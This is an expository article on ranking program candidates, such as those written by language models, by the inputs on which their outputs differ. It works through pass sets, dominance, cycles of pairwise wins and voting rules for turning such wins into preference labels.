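# Ranking solutions that each fail on inputs where another succeeds

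## Comparing two solutions by an input on which they differ

One way to compare two programs written for the same task is to find an input on which their outputs differ and judge the outputs instead of the programs. Researchers use this method to pick the best of several programs written by a language model, and to produce training data for such models. The result is easy to interpret when only one program succeeds where the other fails, but harder when each succeeds on some input where the other fails. With three or more programs, the wins can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Anyone who wants to rank the programs or train a model on the results then has to decide how much weight to give such wins.

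### Judging an output instead of a program

The method is appealing because even experts find it hard to tell whether a program is correct by reading it. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, finds the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. This query is wrong, although it looks right. On a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, it returns "Alice", and someone who doesn't know SQL can see that this is a mistake because no student owns both animals.

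Zhong and colleagues built an annotation system on this idea. The language model Codex proposes candidate SQL queries, a search procedure looks for a small database on which they disagree, and a person picks the right output. Eleven university students with no experience of SQL worked through 240 requests, on databases of about eight records, and picked the right option 72% of the time. The system then combined their answers with Codex's estimate of which query was most likely. Its choice was correct for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice alone. The database experts who wrote the original queries for the same requests also reached 75%. The comparison with the experts may slightly favor the system, because two of the researchers used it to draw up the answer key, although they kept the experts' version wherever a request was ambiguous.

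Tests can also help programmers choose among suggested programs. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers were given three small Python tasks, each with five suggested programs of which at most one was correct. Programmers who went straight to the suggestions were correct 40% of the time. When they first answered whether two tests should pass, and the tool removed the suggestions that conflicted with their answers, they were correct 84% of the time. Part of that gain presumably came from having a shorter list to read. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were correct 64% of the time, but the difference from 40% was not statistically significant.

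One error came from a task to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the test list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to supply the output wrote 3. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but Fakhoury and colleagues concede that these participants might also have accepted a proposed 3.

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 18 computer science students, who answered 64.1% of questions correctly when they had to give the output for a specific input, and 88.5% when they chose among descriptions of general behaviour, such as whether a program should return one row per user. Accuracy on the single-input questions was 86.7% for tables, but between 54% and 58% for nested data files and for photographs, where participants had to find and identify objects. The systems that posed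 these questions picked inputs that would eliminate many candidates, and such inputs can be laborious to judge, whereas Zhong and colleagues deliberately kept their databases small. An output is therefore often easier to judge than a program, but the advantage depends on the chosen input, and people still make many mistakes.

### What a differing input proves

In an example from *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018), the task is to take a natural number s and return a number between s² and s³, inclusive. The paper lists ten programs for this task, P0 to P9. P4 returns s unchanged, P5 returns 2s³ − 3s² + 2, and P6 returns s⁴ − 5s.

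| Input s | Permitted outputs | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, right | 2, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 1 | 1, right | 1, right | −4, wrong |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 2, wrong | 6, right | 6, right |
| 3 | 9 to 27 | 3, wrong | 29, wrong | 66, wrong |

All three programs are wrong whenever s is at least 3. P4's output is below s², while P5's exceeds s³ by s²(s − 3) + 2 and P6's exceeds it by s(s³ − s² − 5), both of which are positive for these values of s. The table therefore includes every correct answer the three programs give.

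A distinguishing input is one on which two candidates give different outputs. Input 3 distinguishes P4 from P5, because one returns 3 and the other 29. Anyone can check this by running both programs, without knowing the task. In *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), a language model proposes an input on which two programs should differ, and the system runs both to check that they do before accepting the input.

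If the programs are deterministic, a distinguishing input proves that they compute different functions. Both may still be wrong on that input, as P4 and P5 are on input 3. Both may also be right if the task permits more than one output. For example, P7 returns s² and P8 returns s³, so on input 2 they give 4 and 8, and the task permits both. A difference shows that at least one program has failed only when the task has exactly one right output per input.

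Distinguishing inputs come from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or specifications. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) adopts an earlier definition, in which two programs both fit everything known so far but differ on the new input. Learning the right output for that input therefore eliminates at least one of them. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) treats the search as a type of query: given some examples and a program that fits them, does another program also fit them but behave differently on some input? The query is useful when checking a program against its full specification would take too much computation, as in working out what disguised malware does.

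When two programs differ, we need verdicts to learn which did better. A verdict is the judgement that a candidate's output on one input is right or wrong, and the oracle is the person, reference program, checker or language model that gives it. A witness is a distinguishing input on which one candidate is right and the other wrong, and it counts for the right candidate against the wrong one. Input 0 is a witness for P4 against P5. In this example the oracle can be a two-line checker that compares the output with s² and s³; in the case of the two Alices it was a person looking at a small table. On a yes-or-no task with one right answer per input, every distinguishing input is a witness, and the oracle only has to decide which candidate it counts for.

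A witness and a sound verdict show that the losing program is not fully correct and that it does worse than the winner on at least one input. The winner may still be a poor solution. P4, for example, beats P5 on input 0 but is wrong on every input from 2 upwards.

The verdict can also go wrong on an easy input if both outputs are wrong. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ask a language model which of two outputs suits the task better, and it has to pick one even when neither is correct. In their example, the task is to compute the length of a string, and two faulty programs return 5 and 4 for "Banana". Whichever output the model picks, the system records a win for a program that failed on that input. This does little harm if a correct program is among the candidates and the only aim is to find it, because with accurate verdicts that program still beats all the faulty ones. It matters more if no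 candidate is correct, or if somebody uses every recorded win as training data.

Failing to find an input on which two programs differ does not prove that they are the same. Barnaby and colleagues ran two older methods that query an oracle until all the remaining candidates agree on a fixed set of inputs. The oracle always answered correctly, but on tasks that transform tables and nested data files, the methods ended with a wrong program more than a fifth of the time, mostly because the remaining candidates agreed on the fixed inputs but differed on others.

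### Pass sets, and wins that run in a circle

The pass set of a candidate is the set of inputs on which it is right; Benabdelali and colleagues call it the competence domain. For P4 it is {0, 1}, for P5 {1, 2} and for P6 {0, 2}. Witnesses can then be read off from the sets. If Pass(A) is the pass set of A, the witnesses for A against B are

Pass(A) \ Pass(B),

the inputs in A's set that are missing from B's.

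A dominates B if A is right on every input where B is right and on at least one more. Benabdelali and colleagues call such a program strictly more correct. For example, P4 dominates P1, which always returns 0 and is right only on input 0. P7 is right on every input and dominates P4, P5 and P6.

None of P4, P5 and P6 dominates another. Of the inputs 0, 1 and 2, P4 fails only on 2, P5 only on 0, and P6 only on 1. So in any pair, each program succeeds on an input where the other fails. Two such inputs are called mutual witnesses. They show that the two programs are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other, and that both are faulty.

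Now suppose that someone looks for a witness for each pair and stops at the first one found. The search might turn up these three:

- P4 beats P5 on input 0.
- P5 beats P6 on input 1.
- P6 beats P4 on input 2.

This is a cycle, a chain of recorded wins that returns to its start. Each entry is true and can be checked against the table, but together they give no ranking. If the search had found the other witness for every pair, the cycle would have run the opposite way. Of the eight ways to record one witness per pair, two give a cycle and the other six give the six possible rankings of the three programs. Someone who recorded only one win per pair could therefore report any ranking, or none, without a false entry.

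Recording both witnesses for each pair replaces the circular ranking with three ties, because the net witness count (the number of witnesses for A against B minus the number for B against A) is then zero for every pair. The three programs are equally good if inputs 0, 1 and 2 matter equally, but a user who expects to enter 0 far more often than 2 has good reason to prefer P4 to P5.

### What the comparisons are for

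Most uses require turning the witnesses into a preference label, a record that A is preferred to B, that they tie, or that A is preferred with some probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the usual form as one response preferred over another in a given context. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares two short segments of a system's behaviour. The label puts all its weight on the segment the person prefers, or half on each if the segments seem equally good. If the person marks the segments as incomparable, the pair stays out of the database. "Incomparable" there means that the person could not decide. P4 and P5 are incomparable because they have mutual witnesses, and knowing every output of both would not change that.

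The simplest use of a label is to choose one candidate and discard the others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, do this with inputs that a language model writes separately for each pair of candidates. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) instead runs every candidate on the same set of tests and keeps the one that passes the most. P4, P5 and P6 would each pass two tests if the set consisted of inputs 0, 1 and 2. Counting passes can produce a tie like this one, but not a cycle in which each candidate beats the next and the last beats the first.

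Labels can also become preference pairs, which train a model to produce outputs like the preferred one, or they can supply a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* turns labels into rewards by fitting a function that scores each segment. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring a segment depends exponentially on its score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of recovering scores from pairwise comparisons. The cycle above does not fit this model, because P4's score would have to exceed P5's, P5's would have to exceed P6's, and P6's would have to exceed P4's, which is impossible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes more generally that comparison data need not come from underlying scores, and examines what the fitted scores mean when the data does not.

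A cycle among poor candidates does no harm if a correct program ranks above them and the goal is only to find that program. It does affect a training procedure that learns from every pair, because those comparisons depend on which distinguishing inputs the search happened to find.

The example raises three questions. When do witnesses rank a set of candidates, when do they leave pairs incomparable, and when can the recorded wins form a cycle? What label should a pair receive when each candidate has a witness against the other? If the label depends on how many witnesses each side has, can someone raise the count without writing a better program?

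## Proofs about when witnesses leave solutions unranked or ranked in a circle

A witness shows that one program did better than another on one input. The other inputs determine whether it also ranks the two programs, and whether many such results fit into one ranking depends on how they were collected. If every verdict is a correct pass or fail, short proofs settle most of these questions.

### When one program is better for every user

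Benabdelali and colleagues call program A more correct than program B if A's pass set contains all of B's, so the term covers both dominance and equal pass sets. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) describes the result as a partial ordering with the correct programs at the top. This ordering leaves some pairs of programs unranked.

This definition is closely tied to reliability, the probability that a program is right on an input drawn at random. Reliability depends on the distribution, which states how likely each input is and so describes one particular use of the program. Benabdelali and colleagues infer that a more correct program is at least as reliable under any distribution. The reverse also holds, which makes the two properties equivalent:

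A is more correct than B if and only if A is at least as reliable as B under every distribution of inputs.

If A is more correct than B, then A passes every input that B passes, so A is at least as reliable as B under every distribution. Conversely, if A is not more correct than B, then B passes some input x that A fails, so x is a witness for B against A. Under a distribution that always draws x, B has reliability 1 and A has reliability 0, so A is less reliable than B.

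The proof works for any distribution that draws x more than half the time, so it doesn't depend on a user who always enters x, which no real user does. Under such a distribution, B is right more than half the time and A less than half, whatever they do on the other inputs.

It follows that no ranking of two programs with mutual witnesses holds for every user. Inputs on which both are right, or both wrong, cancel out of the comparison, which leaves

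reliability of A − reliability of B = weight of the witnesses for A − weight of the witnesses for B,

where the weight of an input is its probability. The programs P4, P5 and P6 from the earlier example, which miss inputs 2, 0 and 1 respectively, show how much can turn on these weights. For a user who enters only 0, 1 and 2, the reliability of each program is 1 minus the weight of the input it misses.

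| Share of inputs 0, 1 and 2 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 80% | 50% | 70% | P4, P6, P5 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 70% | 80% | 50% | P5, P4, P6 |
| 30%, 20%, 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% | P6, P5, P4 |

Each program comes first for one of the three users, and other weights give the other three possible orders. No single user gets a cycle, because each user ranks the programs by a number, their reliability.

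Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili count part of a program as a fault only if some replacement for it makes the program strictly more correct. Suppose a patch repairs ten inputs and breaks one. The old and new programs then have mutual witnesses, so by this definition the patch has not removed a fault, although most users would probably prefer the new version.

Diallo and colleagues propose checking a patch by testing the new program on inputs that the old one passes. In one of their examples, a program should add up entries 1 to N of a list but adds entries 0 to N − 1, so it is right only when entry 0 equals entry N. A patched version has to be right on all of those lists and on at least one other. Any failure on the lists that the old program gets right is a witness for the old program. Diallo and colleagues also recommend recording which program passed each test, since a new program can do better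 overall just because the old one fails often.

All of this assumes that a program gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. For programs whose output can vary, *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) adds the condition that, on inputs where B can give a right output, any wrong output A can give must be one that B can also give. This condition ignores how often each output occurs, so two programs with the same possible outputs count as equally correct even if B errs once in a hundred runs and A errs 99 times. The theorem about reliability therefore doesn't carry over to programs whose output can vary.

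### How rare dominance becomes

We can use a simple model to calculate how often one program is more correct than another. Suppose that candidates A and B each pass any given input with probability p, and that all the results are independent. On a single input, A passes and B fails with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The chance that m inputs include no witness for A is therefore (1 − p(1 − p))^m, and the chance is the same for B.

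The two candidates are comparable if at least one of them has no witness. Adding the two chances counts one case twice, namely that neither has a witness because both pass exactly the same inputs. That case has probability (p² + (1 − p)²)^m. The chance that the candidates are comparable is thus

2(1 − p(1 − p))^m − (p² + (1 − p)²)^m.

| Chance of passing each input | 20 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
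| 50% | 0.6% | below 0.0001% |
| 90% | 28% | 0.016% |
| 99% | 97% | 60% |

Two candidates that each pass 90% of inputs have a 28% chance of being comparable when there are 20 inputs, and about a 1 in 6,000 chance when there are 100. About 2 of those 28 percentage points come from pairs that pass exactly the same inputs, so neither candidate dominates the other.

Candidates of very different quality are easier to rank. If A passes each input with probability 99% and B with probability 50%, then on 100 inputs A is more correct than B about 61% of the time. Dominance therefore helps least in choosing between programs of similar quality, which is often the choice people need help with.

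Real programs violate the independence assumption because their errors cluster. A program that mishandles empty lists may fail every test that contains one. Suppose that 100 inputs fall into 20 groups of five, and that each program passes or fails each group as a whole. The formula then applies with m = 20 instead of m = 100, and the chance for two 90% programs rises from 0.016% to 28%.

Candidates may also fail on the same difficult inputs, especially if one model wrote them all. If d is the chance that only A passes an input, and also the chance that only B does, the formula becomes 2(1 − d)^m − (1 − 2d)^m. For two independent programs that each pass 90% of inputs, d is 9%. If shared difficulties lower d to 2%, the chance that the two programs are comparable on 100 inputs is about 25%.

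In an extreme case, every pair is comparable. Benabdelali and colleagues build a program that counts the letters, digits and other symbols in a string. Their first working version is right only on strings of capital letters. The next is right on all strings of letters, a third also handles digits, and the last handles all strings. Each version adds a case and breaks none, so the pass sets form a chain. Dependence can also reduce comparability, as it does for P4, P5 and P6, which each miss a different input. The formula is therefore a baseline for unrelated errors, not a forecast for a particular set of programs.

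Adding inputs never makes an incomparable pair of programs comparable, because the witnesses against each program remain, but it can reveal a witness against a program that seemed to dominate. Two inputs and four correct verdicts are enough to prove that two programs are incomparable, whereas proving dominance by testing requires checking every input on which the supposedly worse program is right. *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* introduces the idea of certifying dominance and incomparability from individual test results, and uses it to prove that some search methods outperform others on average for this class of problems.

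### Why a common pool rules out cycles

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. An alternative is to count witnesses and prefer the candidate with more of them. These preferences cannot form a cycle if every candidate is tested on the same inputs and each verdict is either pass or fail.

To see why, let k be the number of inputs in the common pool that both A and B pass. A's total number of passes is k plus the number of witnesses for A against B. B's total is k plus the number of witnesses for B against A. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

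net witness count for A against B = passes by A − passes by B.

A therefore beats B exactly when A passes more inputs. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, then A would have to pass more inputs than itself, which is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles, and it still works if inputs have different weights, provided that each input has the same weight in every comparison.

The margins also add up. If A leads B by 3 witnesses and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 5. A reader can check this from a table of pairwise results alone. If the margins don't add up, they cannot come from full counts on a common pool with consistent verdicts.

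The economist Ken-Ichi Inada showed a similar result for elections in 1964. Majority comparisons cannot form a cycle if every voter divides the candidates into those they approve of and those they don't, with no preference inside either group. Each input can be treated as such a voter, with the solutions that pass it as the approved candidates. A majority vote between A and B then gives the same result as the net witness count.

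Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn later studied approval voting, in which voters can approve of any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If every voter has only two levels of preference and approves of exactly the candidates in the upper level, no other candidate beats the winner by majority. Counting how many tests each program passes is the same procedure with inputs in place of voters.

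The proof requires a candidate to keep the same verdict on an input in every comparison, but the verdict doesn't have to be right. If a faulty checker always marks P4 wrong on input 0, the result will still be a ranking, though it may be a bad one.

### What lets a cycle in

If a search looks for different inputs for each pair of programs, the comparisons no longer share a common pool of inputs. Suppose we compare P4 with P5 on inputs 0 and 1, P5 with P6 on inputs 1 and 2, and P6 with P4 on inputs 0 and 2. P4 passes both inputs in the first comparison and P5 passes only input 1, so P4 wins by one witness. P5 beats P6 in the same way, and P6 beats P4. Each verdict is correct and counts every witness among the inputs used, but the three wins form a cycle. Running all three programs on inputs 0, 1 and 2 gives a three-way tie instead.

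Missing results can have the same effect even if everyone intended to use a common pool. Suppose that timeouts in the test system leave P4 without a verdict on input 1, P5 without one on input 2 and P6 without one on input 0. If each comparison uses only inputs on which both programs have a verdict, each pair is compared on a single input. P4 beats P5 on input 0, P5 beats P6 on input 1, and P6 beats P4 on input 2.

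As the earlier example showed, this cycle can also arise from a complete table of results if the search keeps only one witness per pair, so that the record omits any witness for the loser.

Wrong verdicts can cause cycles when the verdict on an output varies from one comparison to the next. This can easily happen if a judge sees two outputs at a time and has to choose one. For example, P4, P5 and P6 return 3, 29 and 66 on input 3, all of them wrong. A judge might prefer 3 to 29, 29 to 66, and 66 to 3, forming a cycle on a single input. If the judge chose at random each time, the three comparisons would form a cycle with probability one quarter. Fixing one verdict for each output before comparing any programs prevents such cycles.

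Graded outcomes can produce a cycle without any of these problems. Suppose that three programs always give right answers and differ only in their running times, in seconds:

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

X is faster than Y on inputs 1 and 2, Y is faster than Z on inputs 1 and 3, and Z is faster than X on inputs 2 and 3. Each program beats the next in a circle, by two inputs to one. This happens even though all three programs run on the same inputs, the measurements are exact and the comparison uses all of them. The proof fails because the number of inputs on which X is faster than Y is no longer the difference between a score for X and a score for Y. In the voting version, each input now has three levels of preference, which is enough for a cycle.

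A time limit turns each result back into a pass or a fail. With a limit of two seconds, each program passes two inputs, so all three tie. Adding up the times also avoids a cycle, since each program takes six seconds in total. Unlike the time limit, the total depends on how far a run exceeds two seconds. If X took 30 seconds instead of 3 on input 3, the total would put X last, but counting wins would still give the same cycle and the time limit would still give a tie.

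Ranking candidates by dominance also avoids circular rankings. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) show that a large class of problems in coevolution, a search method in which candidates and tests develop together, fits into an ordered space with several dimensions. One can picture each candidate as a point whose coordinates are its results on the tests. One candidate then ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

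This relation cannot run in a circle, because if X is at least as good as Y on every input, and Y is at least as good as Z on every input, then X is at least as good as Z on every input. For pass/fail tests, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, derive the same property from the fact that if one set contains a second, and the second contains a third, then the first contains the third. In the table of running times, every program is faster than each of the others on some input, so the three pairs that formed a cycle are incomparable under dominance.

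The running times match the results of rock, paper, scissors when a win scores 1, a draw 2 and a loss 3, and each move plays against rock, paper and scissors in that order. Paper scores 1, 2, 3, like X. Rock scores 2, 3, 1, like Y, and scissors scores 3, 1, 2, like Z. A presentation slide called *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* proposes taking as the solution all candidates that no other candidate dominates, which for this game means all three moves. This describes the results accurately but doesn't help anyone who has to pick one candidate.

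### Why a correct program stays out of every cycle

A witness against a program is an input on which that program is wrong. A fully correct program has no such input, so it can never lose a comparison decided by a true witness. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so a cycle of true witnesses can contain only flawed programs.

This holds even if the search uses different inputs for each pair or keeps only one witness per pair. Every flawed program is wrong on at least one valid input, where a correct program beats it. If the search misses that input, the correct program ties at worst. If the search is thorough enough, a single correct program among flawed ones is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other candidate. Two correct programs tie with each other.

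Flawed programs can form a cycle even if one of them dominates another. In Benabdelali and colleagues' list, P1 is right only on input 0 and P3 only on input 2. P4 dominates P1 and beats it on input 1, P1 beats P3 on input 0, and P3 beats P4 on input 2. All three witnesses are true, but only P4's win over P1 reflects dominance.

At least two of the pairs in such a cycle must be incomparable, however long the cycle is. A true witness between two comparable programs means that the winner dominates the loser. If every win in the cycle but one reflected dominance, those wins would form a chain, and the program at its start would dominate the program at its end. The remaining win would then need a true witness for the dominated program against the one that dominates it, which cannot exist. So if all the witnesses in a cycle are known to be true, every program in it is faulty and at least two of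 the pairs have mutual witnesses.

The argument depends heavily on the oracle. Suppose the task permits several right answers, but the oracle accepts only outputs that match those of a single reference program. If P7 is the reference in the earlier task, the oracle rejects P8's output on input 2, which is different but also right, and so records a false witness against a correct program.

Invalid inputs cause a similar problem. A program for positive numbers shouldn't lose because it crashes on a negative one. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili avoid this with an oracle that passes every program on any input the specification doesn't cover, so an invalid input cannot become a witness for either side.

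The result is even weaker when outcomes are graded. X, Y and Z are all correct, but their running times form a cycle. A safe candidate here would have to be at least as fast as every other program on every input, and such a program may not exist.

Some problems have a candidate that nothing can beat. Jaśkowski and Krawiec discuss a version of Nim in which players take sticks from two piles, one of one stick and one of three, and whoever takes the last stick loses. After merging strategies that always give the same results, they have six strategies for the first player and nine for the second. One first-player strategy beats all nine, so it corresponds to a fully correct program. Two other first-player strategies are incomparable, because each beats an opponent that the other loses to.

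### A small pool that preserves every dominance relation

A common pool prevents cycles, but the set of all possible inputs is usually too large to run. *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (De Jong and Pollack, 2003) shows that a much smaller pool, called a complete evaluation set, can preserve every dominance relation among a given set of candidates. For pass/fail verdicts, a pool is complete if, for all candidates A and B in that set, it contains a witness for A against B whenever one exists among all possible inputs.

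To build such a pool, one can look for witnesses in both directions for every pair of candidates, keep one for each direction that has any, and run all candidates on all the inputs kept. With n candidates there are n(n − 1) directions, so the pool needs at most n(n − 1) inputs, or 90 for ten candidates, even if the task has infinitely many. De Jong and Pollack state the slightly looser bound of n².

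By definition, A dominates B if a witness exists for A against B and none exists for B against A. The complete pool contains a witness for a given direction exactly when one exists among all inputs. Checking the pool therefore gives the same result as checking every input, whether one solution dominates the other, the two are incomparable, or their pass sets are equal.

De Jong and Pollack illustrate the idea with three candidates and three tests. The first candidate passes only test 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes tests 1 and 2. Each candidate has a witness against each of the others, except that the first has none against the third. The third therefore dominates the first, while the second is incomparable with both. Without test 3, the second candidate would pass no tests and would wrongly appear to be dominated by the other two.

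The bound is often higher than necessary. For P4, P5 and P6 it is six inputs, but inputs 0, 1 and 2 provide a witness in every direction. For the six first-player strategies in the Nim example it is 30 tests, but Jaśkowski and Krawiec preserve every dominance relation with four of the nine opponents.

The theorem also covers qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as separate skills in a game. De Jong and Pollack require that a candidate get a higher result than another on at least one test if it is better in any underlying quality, and on no test if it is better in none. Dominance on a complete evaluation set then matches dominance on the underlying qualities. Wrong verdicts break this requirement, because a candidate can gain a higher result without being better at anything.

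A complete pool doesn't preserve the size of a lead. Suppose A is right only on inputs 1 to 99 and B only on inputs 100 and 101. Inputs 1 and 100 form a complete pool for these two candidates, on which they tie with one pass each. Adding input 101 keeps the pool complete but puts B ahead by two passes to one, although A leads by 99 to 2 on the full set. Both pools correctly show that the pair is incomparable, but estimating which program is more reliable requires inputs that reflect how people will use the programs.

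De Jong and Pollack note that a search will eventually find a complete pool if it has some chance of generating every possible test and keeps each test that separates a pair in a new direction. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so after any fixed amount of searching, the pool may still lack witnesses that are hard to find.

A pool of tests that is complete for one set of candidates may also become inadequate when new candidates arrive. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (De Jong, 2004) gives an example in which one candidate passes test A but not test B. Someone discards test A because it seems redundant, and then a new candidate arrives that passes B but not A. With only test B left, the new candidate seems to dominate the old one and replaces it, so the ability to pass test A is lost. Keeping both tests would have shown that the two candidates are incomparable.

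Keeping some dominated candidates as a reserve doesn't solve this. De Jong considers an archive that keeps n layers of candidates and the tests that separate them. The first layer holds the candidates that no other dominates, the second holds those that no other dominates once the first layer is removed, and so on. He starts with n + 1 candidates, each of which passes every test its predecessor passes and one more. The weakest falls outside the n layers, so the archive drops it. All the remaining candidates pass the test that only the weakest failed, so that test no longer separates any of them and the archive drops it too.

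New candidates then arrive one at a time, each passing all the tests still in the archive and one new test that only it passes. Each arrival pushes out the oldest candidate. After n arrivals, every candidate that passed the first test is gone, and the newcomers may all fail it. The construction works for any n, so no fixed number of layers prevents this loss. Keeping every candidate and every test would prevent it but would soon take a lot of computation. De Jong proves that an archive with more selective rules can also prevent it.

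## Proofs about rules that turn witnesses into a preference label

Selecting or training programs requires choosing a rule that turns witnesses into preference labels. Some rules need a verdict for every candidate on every input, while others need only a list of which candidate beat which. The main rules all agree when every candidate has a pass/fail verdict on the same inputs, but they can disagree when a search keeps only one witness per pair, and then a single choice of input can change the result.

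### Four programs and six recorded wins

The three programs in the earlier cycle, P4, P5 and P6, have pass sets {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {0, 2}. Adding P1, which is right only on input 0, makes six pairs. Suppose that a search keeps the first witness it finds for each pair:

| Recorded win | Input | Inputs that favor the loser |
|---|---|---|
| P4 beats P5 | 0 | 2 |
| P5 beats P6 | 1 | 0 |
| P6 beats P4 | 2 | 1 |
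| P4 beats P1 | 1 | none |
| P6 beats P1 | 2 | none |
| P1 beats P5 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

All six wins are true. P4 and P6 dominate P1, so no further input could show P1 succeeding where either of them fails. P1's win over P5 is recorded the same way, but P5 is right on two of the three inputs and P1 on only one.

### Rules that need every verdict

The most cautious rule labels a pair only if one candidate dominates the other. Here it ranks P4 and P6 above P1 and leaves the other four pairs unlabeled. As shown earlier, its labels cannot form a cycle, and they hold for every user. However, the six recorded wins are not enough to apply the rule, because they don't show that P4 is correct on every input where P1 is.

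On a common pool, P4, P5 and P6 each pass two inputs and P1 passes one. Counting passes therefore labels each of the three as better than P1 and as tied with the other two. This rule assumes that all inputs in the pool matter equally, and it favors the candidate with more passes even when the pair is incomparable.

If some inputs matter more than others, each can have a weight w(x), and a candidate's score is the total weight of the inputs it passes. When the weights are the probabilities of the inputs, the score is the candidate's reliability. P1 scores w(0) and P5 scores w(1) + w(2), so P1 ranks above P5 only for users who enter 0 more than half the time. For a user who enters 0, 1 and 2 respectively 60%, 15% and 25% of the time, the scores are 85% for P6, 75% for P4, 60% for P1 and 40% for P5.

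The weight can also reflect how harmful a failure is, for example by multiplying the probability of each input by the harm a wrong answer would do there. The resulting preferences still cannot form a cycle.

Harm may also depend on how wrong the output is. Suppose inputs 0 to 3 are equally likely and harm is the distance from the nearest permitted output. The total distances are 4 for P5, 8 for P4, 14 for P1 and 44 for P6. P6 comes last mainly because it returns 66 on input 3, where the largest permitted output is 27. All four programs fail on that input, so it is not a witness for any of them and has no effect under pass/fail rules. The totals still rank the programs because each program has a single number.

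### Rules that need only the recorded wins

Copeland's rule ranks candidates by the number of opponents they beat, usually with half a point for a tie. P4 has two wins, over P5 and P1, and P6 has two, over P4 and P1. P5 beats only P6, and P1 beats only P5. The rule counts every pair equally, regardless of how many witnesses each side has. P4, P5 and P6 would tie if they were the only candidates. Including P1 puts P6 above P5, although P5 won the only recorded comparison between them.

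Kemeny's rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest recorded wins. Here that order is P6, P4, P1, P5, which contradicts only P5's win over P6. To see that no other order does as well, consider two of the cycles in the record:

- P4 beats P5, P5 beats P6, and P6 beats P4.
- P1 beats P5, P5 beats P6, and P6 beats P1.

Every order contradicts at least one win in each cycle. The cycles share only P5's win over P6, so an order that contradicts only one win must contradict that one. The other five wins then determine the full order.

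This happens to be the right order for the user with proportions of 60%, 15% and 25%, but the search used no information about such a user. P1 ranks above P5 only because the search stopped at input 0 when comparing them.

Kemeny's rule also becomes slow to compute as the number of candidates grows. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and no known method is fast in every case. *Metritocracy* (2025) mentions a proposal to approximate the rule with the Borda count, which ranks candidates by their average share of wins against the others. When each pair has exactly one recorded win, the Borda count gives the same order as Copeland's rule.

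A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability instead of a rank. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) defines it through a game in which each player picks a mix of candidates and the margin between the two candidates drawn is the payoff. Let m(A, B) be 1 if A beat B, −1 if B beat A, and 0 if they tied or are the same candidate. A mix that gives candidate A the probability p(A) is a maximal lottery if, for every candidate B,

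Σ p(A) m(A, B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all candidates A. In other words, no candidate beats the mix on average. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds such a mix efficiently.

For the six wins, the maximal lottery gives P4, P5 and P6 a probability of 1/3 each. Against any of those three, this mix wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, so its average is 0. Against P1, its average is (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, because P4 and P6 win and P5 loses. No other mix is a maximal lottery, because any mix that includes P1 loses on average to the equal mix, and any unequal mix of the other three loses on average to one of them.

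A system could use this lottery by drawing a program at random for each input. It would then have a two-thirds chance of being right on each of inputs 0, 1 and 2, whereas any single program is always wrong on at least one of them. Running P4, P5 and P6 together and taking the most common output would do better here, because it gives the right answer on all three inputs.

### The other witness between P1 and P5

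If the search had tried input 1 first when it compared P1 with P5, it would have recorded a win for P5. The other five records would be the same.

| Rule | P1 beats P5 | P5 beats P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | P4 and P6 above P1, no other labels | unchanged |
| Pass count | 2, 2, 2 for P4, P5, P6 and 1 for P1 | unchanged |
| Copeland | 2 for P4 and P6, 1 for P5 and P1 | 2 for P4, P5 and P6, 0 for P1 |
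| Kemeny | P6, P4, P1, P5 | P1 last, with three possible orders above it |
| Maximal lottery | a third each for P4, P5 and P6 | unchanged |

With the new record, P1 loses to all the others. The only remaining cycle is among P4, P5 and P6, and Kemeny's rule can break it equally well at any of its three wins.

A search that kept one witness for each side would record a tie between P1 and P5. Copeland's rule would then give 1.5 points to P5 and 0.5 to P1. Under Kemeny's rule, four orders would tie with two contradictions each. The maximal lottery would again stay the same.

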